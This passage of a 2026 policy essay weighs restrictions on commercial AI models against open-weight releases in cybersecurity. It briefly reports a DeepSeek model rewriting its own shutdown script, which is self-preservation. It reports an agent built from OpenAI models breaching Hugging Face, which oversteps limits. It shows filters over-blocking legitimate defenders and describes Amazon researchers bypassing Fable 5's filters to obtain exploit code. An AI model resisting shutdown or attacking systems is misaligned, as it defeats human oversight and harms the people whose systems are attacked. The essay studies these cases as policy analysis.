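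Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, and noted that Z.ai's wording echoed Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 immediately, so the delay applied mainly to the weights. While the model ran only on its own servers, Z.ai could screen requests and monitor the model's reasoning. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

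Z.ai also presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

Outside observers disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. He took this as a sign that China's management of open-weight risks was maturing. Nathan Lambert approved of some of Z.ai's steps but wrote that this type of safety "barely matters" when the weights are about to come out, because if GLM-5.3 did not spread the ability, another model would.

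*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. It reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but people with no stake in that competition shared his worry.

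The weights came out on schedule. The Italian IT company Noze dates the release to 25 August, while the Chinese news site ITHome reported that Z.ai announced it on the evening of 28 August. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times, and volunteers had made compressed versions that need less hardware.

If defenders repair 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month, as in the earlier example, they fix only about five out of 100 in two weeks. The early partners may have fixed more, because they could use the model to look for the flaws it was best at finding. Z.ai has not shown how many flaws anyone repaired during the delay.

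### How far the example spread

Other Chinese developers have since taken similar steps. Moonshot waited about a month before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December. DeepSeek now requires separate approvals to offer a model on its own servers and to publish the weights. Before publishing the weights, it will compare the model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones.

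A test by Concordia AI, published about a week before the policy, illustrates why a company might want two approvals. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them, and a downloaded copy runs without them.

Z.ai did not make safety delays its general practice. In the same month as the GLM-5.3 delay, it revealed that Ox Alpha, an anonymous model people had been trying online, was its smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, and it released the weights at the same time (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026; Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). A smaller model may need less caution. By Noze's count, people downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model in the first days.

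The reason for the precautions is also unclear. Z.ai copied another company's voluntary practice. No American or Chinese law required it to wait, so this is not the California effect, in which companies apply a strict local rule to everything they sell. Z.ai may also have wanted to head off regulation. Three weeks before the announcement, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese technology companies, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

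Beijing had not objected to earlier releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials could tolerate the risk of publishing the models' weights. Companies can also have purely commercial reasons to withhold weights. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Moonshot's technicians said in May that their researchers favoured open releases, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

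Imitation therefore seems to have a real but weak influence on open developers. Z.ai's wording makes a link to Anthropic's practice likely, and an open developer that has delayed one release will find it harder to argue that delay is impossible. But so far companies have copied only the easiest part, waiting a few weeks before they publish the weights.

### Learning from commercial models

Distillation gives commercial companies more direct influence over open models. If much of an open model's ability comes from training on a commercial model's answers, a company that limits access to its API also slows the development of the open models that its blocked users might switch to. In the accounting model, this lowers *r* because those open models are weaker.

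Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence, which covers more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that it traced to three Chinese laboratories. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Both accusers have a stake, since Anthropic competes with these laboratories and the administration wants to protect American investment in AI. The exchanges also show only that the laboratories collected outputs, not how much those outputs improved their models.

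That second question is the main point of dispute. Lambert does not think distillation is the major reason Chinese laboratories keep up, and GLM-5.3 is a good test case. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it almost entirely through more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This required thousands of practice tasks, programs to grade the attempts and computers to run them on. Lambert points out that a company cannot simply distil any of these from a rival's answers.

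The hacking ability seems to have come from the same process. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws in software, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it also became much better at exploiting them, which went beyond what its designers intended. Distillation could still have helped with GLM-5.2 or earlier stages of training. Lambert accepts that Chinese laboratories could use outputs from American models on a large scale.

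Open developers can also buy training data. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) writes that American firms are selling such data to Chinese laboratories, and that the US government could use existing law to stop the sales. Lambert adds that the Chinese laboratories may be buying many of the same practice tasks as their American rivals and releasing the resulting models sooner. Limits on API access would not affect these purchases.

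Lambert's own explanation is mostly about timing. OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model, partly because of testing, while Z.ai probably takes days. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The open model appears to be four months behind, but the American company had finished its model seven months earlier. If new rules add two months of testing, the release moves to June and the apparent lag shrinks to two months, even though the open developer is no faster.

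The effect of that two-month delay depends on how much open developers rely on distillation, which means training on the commercial model's answers. If they learn mainly from their own training, the open model still arrives in August, and outside defenders have had the stronger model for two months instead of four. Early access for trusted defenders, as in Glasswing, would avoid most of that loss. If open developers rely mainly on distillation, they cannot start until June, and the open model arrives in October.

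Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. This view is convincing if open developers can reach those abilities without access to the restricted models, but much less so if they need that access. The evidence on GLM-5.3 suggests that they can achieve the latest gains in hacking without it, but this evidence covers only one laboratory.

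### Hosts, model libraries and rented chips

Most people depend on someone else to use a large open model. They download it from a library such as Hugging Face, send requests to a hosting company that runs it, or rent chips to run it themselves. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Compression can halve that, but few home computers have 375 gigabytes of memory.

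A government can regulate these intermediaries. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Khawam begins with a case from June, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

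Until then, the licensing rules had not applied to open weights because, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* explains, nobody can practically contain weights once they are published. Oddly, this meant the government restricted a model whose weights never left the country but not the models that anyone abroad could copy.

How well a chokepoint works depends on which users have to go through it. Rules for hosting companies would reach businesses that rent access to an open model and customers of apps that run one for them, but not someone with a copy and enough hardware. That last group may grow, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models. GLM-5.3, for example, is about a third the size of Kimi K3 and beats it at building exploits. Z.ai also published instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Chinese-made Ascend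 chips, so controls on American chips would not stop everyone from using it.

In the summer of 2026, American officials discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Many of them host or use such models, or sell the chips to run them, so they have a financial interest in the outcome.

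Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 includes a small control of this kind. A company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before it sells access to the model as a hosted service. This covers the biggest cloud companies but exempts smaller hosts and everyone who runs the model privately. Z.ai alone decides what the review involves, so it could use the clause to screen for safety or to gain an advantage over large competitors. The Flash model's licence has no such clause.

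The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Before that, a Chinese laboratory could train models on Nvidia chips rented in another country without importing any. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

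Suppose Moonshot releases a model every six months, and each one is four months behind the best closed models when it comes out. Its newest model is then between four and ten months behind, and seven on average. If a rule slowed releases to one a year, the range would be four to 16 months and the average ten, giving defenders roughly three more months. The gain is smaller if Z.ai or DeepSeek releases an equally good model in between, so the rule has to slow all the leading laboratories to make much difference.

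The chip rule does not affect models that are already public. It might allow more time to prepare for the next generation, which fits the judgement in Just Security that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The rule also acts directly on open developers, and a government could adopt it with or without a rule for commercial APIs.

### Customers who move to open models

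Restrictions can also drive customers who mean no harm away from commercial models. Their departure counts here as a side effect (*S*) rather than displacement, because they were not trying to misuse anything. It can raise harm if they have more accidents with an unguarded model, or if their money helps open developers build stronger models.

Open models have become popular. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many companies' models through one service. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight. This figure does not describe the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, while many big customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter also measures use in tokens, which gives more weight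 to users who run cheap models all day.

The same figure shows that much open-model use goes through hosting companies, since requests on OpenRouter go to hosted copies. Rules for hosts would therefore affect many users, though probably not those most determined to avoid oversight.

Safety rules probably didn't cause most of the growth in the use of Chinese open models. Downloads of these models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. That was before the US government had restricted any commercial model as it did in June 2026. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme had built a model on it. Low prices and the freedom to modify the models are enough to explain much of this. The download figures also compare only open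 models, so they don't show that anyone switched from a closed model.

The June shutdown is a better test, because Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight for a reason unrelated to price or quality. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley praised GLM-5.2, released that month, for matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent tasks. Weeks later, Lambert was still hearing from AI researchers who used it because it was fast and simple, and partly because nobody could roll it back. Hugging Face used it when American models refused to analyse malicious code during an investigation. These cases show that restrictions can push away legitimate users. Nobody has published figures on how many customers left Anthropic in June, or how many returned when it restored the models on 1 July.

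There is even less evidence that restrictions on commercial models shift investment toward open ones. Z.ai reportedly earns about $1 billion a year, largely by installing its models on customers' own premises, and some of that money presumably pays for the next GLM model. But commercial success can also discourage open releases, since a company with paying customers has more reason to keep its best model closed.

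A commentary in Lawfare rejects the assumption, held by some American policymakers, that any restriction at home gives the market to China. It also calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. The market data can't settle the argument. They show that open models are strong competitors, so a clumsy restriction on commercial models would drive away more customers, but a narrow filter that ordinary customers never notice gives those customers no reason to leave.

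### A game in which a weak rule backfires

A rule can also change how much effort companies put into safety when several of them work on the same product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a developer, which creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts the model for a particular use. The game has four moves:

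1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the general model, or pulls out.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or pulls out. If either company pulls out, both get nothing.

In the full version, the companies choose both how safe the model is and how well it performs. The following example uses invented numbers and a simpler version in which they choose only safety. Suppose customers pay more for a safer product, so each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 2 units of revenue, which the companies have agreed to split equally. Adding an amount *x* of safety costs a company *x*².

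Without any rule, each company adds 0.5 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product's total safety level is then 1, and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8. The developer realises it can add nothing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.8 alone. The developer then collects its half of the revenue, 0.8, at no cost, which is more than the 0.75 it made before. The specialist's profit falls to 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is still better than withdrawing. The product is less safe than it was without the rule.

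| Minimum for developer | Minimum for finished product | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, the rule backfires only if the minimum is between 0.75 and 1. A lower minimum doesn't make it worthwhile for the developer to stop adding safety, and a higher one forces the product above its original safety level. A minimum of 1.2 that applies only to the specialist raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit and adds just enough safety to keep the specialist in business.

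When a rule sets suitable minimums for both companies' safety work, the product becomes safer and both companies earn more. Without a rule, both do too little, because each receives only half of the revenue that its own safety work generates. Each would do more if it could count on the other to do the same, which the rule ensures.

Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring occurs in a wide range of cases, provided the developer would invest something in safety without a rule and the specialist would make a profit. In one of their examples, with three specialists, a rule for specialists alone lowers total safety, as well as safety in two of the three uses. A rule for the developer alone slightly raises safety in all three uses, and a rule for everyone also makes the least safe product safer without any backfiring.

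### Developers and adapters on each route

The game distinguishes companies that develop a model from specialists that adapt it. Both kinds of company work with commercial API models and with open-weight ones, which is the division that matters in partial governance of AI. Anthropic develops Claude and runs the filters on its API, and other businesses build products with it. Z.ai develops GLM-5.3, and hosting companies and other businesses adapt it. A rule for commercial APIs that binds Anthropic covers a developer, so the game's result about weak rules for specialists does not show that such a rule would backfire.

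The warning applies more directly to rules for companies that host open models. If the law makes hosts responsible for filtering and requires nothing of the developer, the developer has less reason to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The danger may be greater than the game suggests, because the game has a single safety level for the finished product, while a downloaded copy has only the safety the developer built in. In the example, a minimum of 1.2 for the specialist makes the hosted product safer but cuts the developer's contribution from 0.5 to 0.1, which is all the safety a private copy has.

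Two of the game's assumptions fit open weights badly. The game assumes that customers pay for safety, but someone who wants to misuse a model would pay to have its safeguards removed. The simple version also assumes that the specialist can add safety but never remove it, whereas anyone with the weights can strip out refusal training. A minimum safety standard for the developer therefore protects private copies only if it requires something hard to undo, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

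An open developer may also have little safety work to cut back. Under a permissive licence, it earns nothing when another company hosts its model, so hosting revenue may never have led it to invest much in safety. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI gave it, so a rule for hosts could not have reduced its refusals on those tasks.

MacCarthy proposes reviewing open models before release and enforcing the result through hosting platforms. This comes closest to the combination that works best in the game, because it puts duties on both developers and downstream companies. But many of the developers are in China, so an American regulator could legally bind the hosts but not those developers.

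## What restrictions cost defenders and other legitimate users

Restricting commercial models can raise total harm even if no attacker switches to an open model. Security staff use commercial models for much the same work as attackers do, because they have to find a weakness before they can repair it. If a restriction takes a model away from both groups, but the attackers have another tool or never used that model, the restriction prevents little harm and slows repairs. In the accounting model, this loss is part of the side effects, *S*.

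Two events in the summer of 2026 give an idea of how restrictions harm legitimate users. In June, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models. In July, the filters on commercial models stopped Hugging Face from analysing an attack on its own systems.

### The June shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to defensive use by a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing.

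The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", which required a licence for access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both affected models for everyone but left its older ones running.

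The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, wrote an equivalent demonstration.

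If that is right, this bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' reasons.

Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
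|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Fortune (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100. The National Security Agency had been using Mythos and was among those affected by the order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

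Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. DW reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

### Did the shutdown lead to GLM-5.2?

Z.ai gave subscribers to its coding service access to GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), so some accounts date the model to 13 June and others to 16 June. CAISI also gives 16 June for the open release. For the three days in between, GLM-5.2 was a commercial service like Claude, hosted on Z.ai's own servers.

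Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the release as the market's response to the directive and write that the timing was no coincidence. They also cite Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana, which advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls".

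They are probably right about the marketing. aloknnikhil's *GLM 5.2 Is Out* links to the announcement by Z.ai's founder, which a forum reader copied in full. The founder regretted the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" and set the launch for 5:21, the time Anthropic had received its order.

GLM-5.2 must have been nearly finished before the directive, because a model of its size takes a long time to train and test. Z.ai had also released earlier GLM models openly. It could have brought the launch forward by some days, but confirming that would require its internal schedule from before 12 June. Its shares closed 32.8% higher on Monday 15 June, according to Chang in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*, but investors were reacting that day to both a new model and a rival's shutdown.

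The shutdown may still have brought GLM-5.2 extra users. A researcher could estimate how many by comparing its growth with that of earlier GLM releases and examining the requests Anthropic's customers sent to other providers between 12 June and 1 July. Even that would measure usage rather than harm, since most of those people were writing ordinary software.

### What eighteen days without the models cost

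More than a hundred executives from technology and security companies, including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration that weekend to say that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, who said the order further shortened the time left to build resilience. She also expected it to harm security teams, many of which employ foreign engineers, because a rule based on nationality can split a team or push its members towards unmonitored workarounds.

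To estimate the first drawback roughly, suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month with the best model and 5% without it. After 18 days, 94 out of 100 weaknesses remain if defenders keep the model and 97 if they lose it. Attackers who already had another tool can exploit the three extra weaknesses until the defenders catch up.

The actual loss may have been smaller. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, and Techzine reported that some Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version. Defenders could also use weaker models. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Mythos on some narrow bug-finding tasks, although in CAISI's broader tests its hacking ability was closer to Opus 4.6's.

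The order probably had little harm to prevent, either. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a bypass of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. An immediate order may still be worth the disruption if officials have good reason to fear a serious bypass and need time to check. But eighteen days was a long time to check one report, and the order shut out vetted defenders using Mythos 5 as well as the public using Fable 5, the model whose filters had failed.

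Better data could settle much of this. Because some partners kept Mythos Preview and others lost access, a researcher could compare how many serious flaws each group fixed per week before, during and after the shutdown. The weeks before the shutdown would help account for any other differences between the groups. To help estimate how much harm the shutdown prevented, Anthropic could use its logs to count how many people tried to misuse Fable 5 in its first three days, and investigators could look for attacks by the same people elsewhere. *Redeploying Fable 5* gives none of these figures.

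One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that the order might discourage AI companies from cooperating voluntarily with government testing. But when the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government more early access to its models.

### Why a filter blocks so many honest requests

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

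When malicious requests are rare, a cautious filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 security-related requests is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99% of malicious requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

Anthropic limits the effect by sending blocked requests to its older Opus 4.8, so a programmer who triggers the filter by accident gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But for people who work in security full time, the filter blocks the requests where they most want the stronger model.

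### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events by sending it to leading AI models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

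The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face did not say which providers had blocked it, and it did not yet know what had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had been testing with their refusals deliberately reduced. The case clearly shows the side effect of restrictions, because filters blocked the investigators while the attacking models ran without the usual ones. It is not an example of displacement, since no criminal had switched from a guarded model to an unguarded one.

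David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, mentioned the Hugging Face case in a post and argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

Filtering commercial models for work such as reading an attack log mainly delays defenders, because attackers can get the same help from an open model. This argument does not apply to abilities that the open model Kimi K3 lacked, such as building the most serious browser exploits.

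Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. That advice suits organisations with engineers and hardware. GLM-5.2's files take up 1.51 terabytes, by Willison's count, and a small hospital that discovers an intruder is unlikely to have a machine ready to run the model. The hospital could rent it from one of nine hosts on OpenRouter, usually for much less than GPT-5.5 costs, but it would be sending its attacker's data, and perhaps its own passwords, to another company.

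In TechRadar's report on the case, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, instead proposed keeping the safeguards and refining who can bypass them.

### Different safeguards for different users

This is the idea behind tiered access. A provider checks who someone is and what they do, then relaxes some of the filters for that person. By the middle of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly three levels:

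| | Everyone | Verified security professionals | Selected organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, with its full filters | Cyber Verification Program, which lifts certain safeguards | Project Glasswing, with access to Mythos |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, with standard safeguards | Trusted Access for Cyber, in which GPT-5.5 refuses less | GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published software flaw. A defender wants exploit code to check that a repair worked. The standard model refuses and suggests safer checks. With trusted access, the same model writes the code but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do so for approved testers. Under trusted access, OpenAI still blocks password theft and attacks on other people's systems, among other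 things.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and it is hardly more capable. By contrast, the public had no Anthropic model of comparable ability to Mythos Preview in April and May. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the general public. It attempted such a release a month later with Fable 5.

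Vetting works only if the person using the account is still the one the provider checked. Stolen API keys are already a problem, and a key to an account with fewer filters is worth more to a criminal. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant login for its most permissive models. It also limits those models to approved uses and monitors for misuse.

Tiers would have helped Hugging Face only if it had already joined one. OpenAI admitted it to Trusted Access for Cyber after the breach.

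### More flaws found than fixed

The best evidence that restricted access helps defenders comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes Mozilla's trial of Mythos Preview. With the model's help, Mozilla tracked down and repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Its earlier search of version 148, using Opus 4.6, had turned up less than a tenth of that number. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

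Results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were less encouraging. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and gave these figures for serious flaws as of 22 May:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Estimates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

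Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, so the rows do not form a strict sequence. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) put the patched share across all severities at about 6% (97 of 1,596).

The security expert Bruce Schneier found these numbers suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic asked readers to trust it instead of releasing details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It was also still early, since maintainers usually get 90 days to patch a flaw. But Anthropic calls part of the delay a genuine problem. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

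If defenders already have a backlog of hundreds of reported flaws waiting for a patch, an 18-day loss of a model they use to find more flaws delays few repairs. The loss delays more repairs if they also use the model to write patches, as many Glasswing partners were doing with Mythos Preview by June.

A weaker but more widely available model did well by comparison. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This isn't a direct comparison of the two models, because these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer. But it does suggest that defenders can gain as much from wide access to a good model as from narrow access to the best one.

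### Who is left out

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations that met its security requirements and whose failure would do the most damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic says in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 members were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those Anthropic expects to need them. OpenAI was less restrictive, and Neowin reported that it had opened the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers.

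Most of the countries are rich. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing reporting by TechCrunch and the Financial Times, says the new members came from countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, Germany, Japan and India. No African or Latin American country is on the list.

Even allies could not rely on access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned during the June shutdown that it no longer could, Techzine reported. When the controls ended, Australians regained access to Fable 5 but not Mythos, according to Information Age. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that such models can help defenders worldwide.

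Supporters of narrow access reasonably reply that outsiders benefit without using the model, because they install browsers and operating systems that its users have fixed. A few hundred well-chosen users can protect billions of people this way, whereas opening access to everyone would also let in attackers.

The reply applies only to shared software. No Glasswing partner will look for flaws in the payroll system that a provincial government commissioned from a local firm. Publishing a patch can also leave organisations outside Glasswing worse off for a time. Attackers can learn from the patch, as the Firefox exploits showed, and organisations with few technical staff tend to install it last.

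How widely to grant access depends on how many attackers would get it and how much more harm it would let them do. Suppose each new defender prevents one unit of harm a year, and each attacker who passes the vetting does 200 more units than before. Widening access then reduces total harm as long as fewer than about one in 200 new accounts belongs to an attacker. If an open model already lets each attacker do 150 of those 200 units, access adds only 50, and the threshold rises to about one in 50.

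The case for denying small defenders access therefore weakens as open models catch up with restricted ones. By September, GLM-5.3 could build exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. From then on, denying a hospital in Ghana access to Mythos Preview would have kept little from attackers, though this was not yet true of Mythos 5. In their announcements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many vetted users have abused their access. A provider would need that number to decide how far to widen access.
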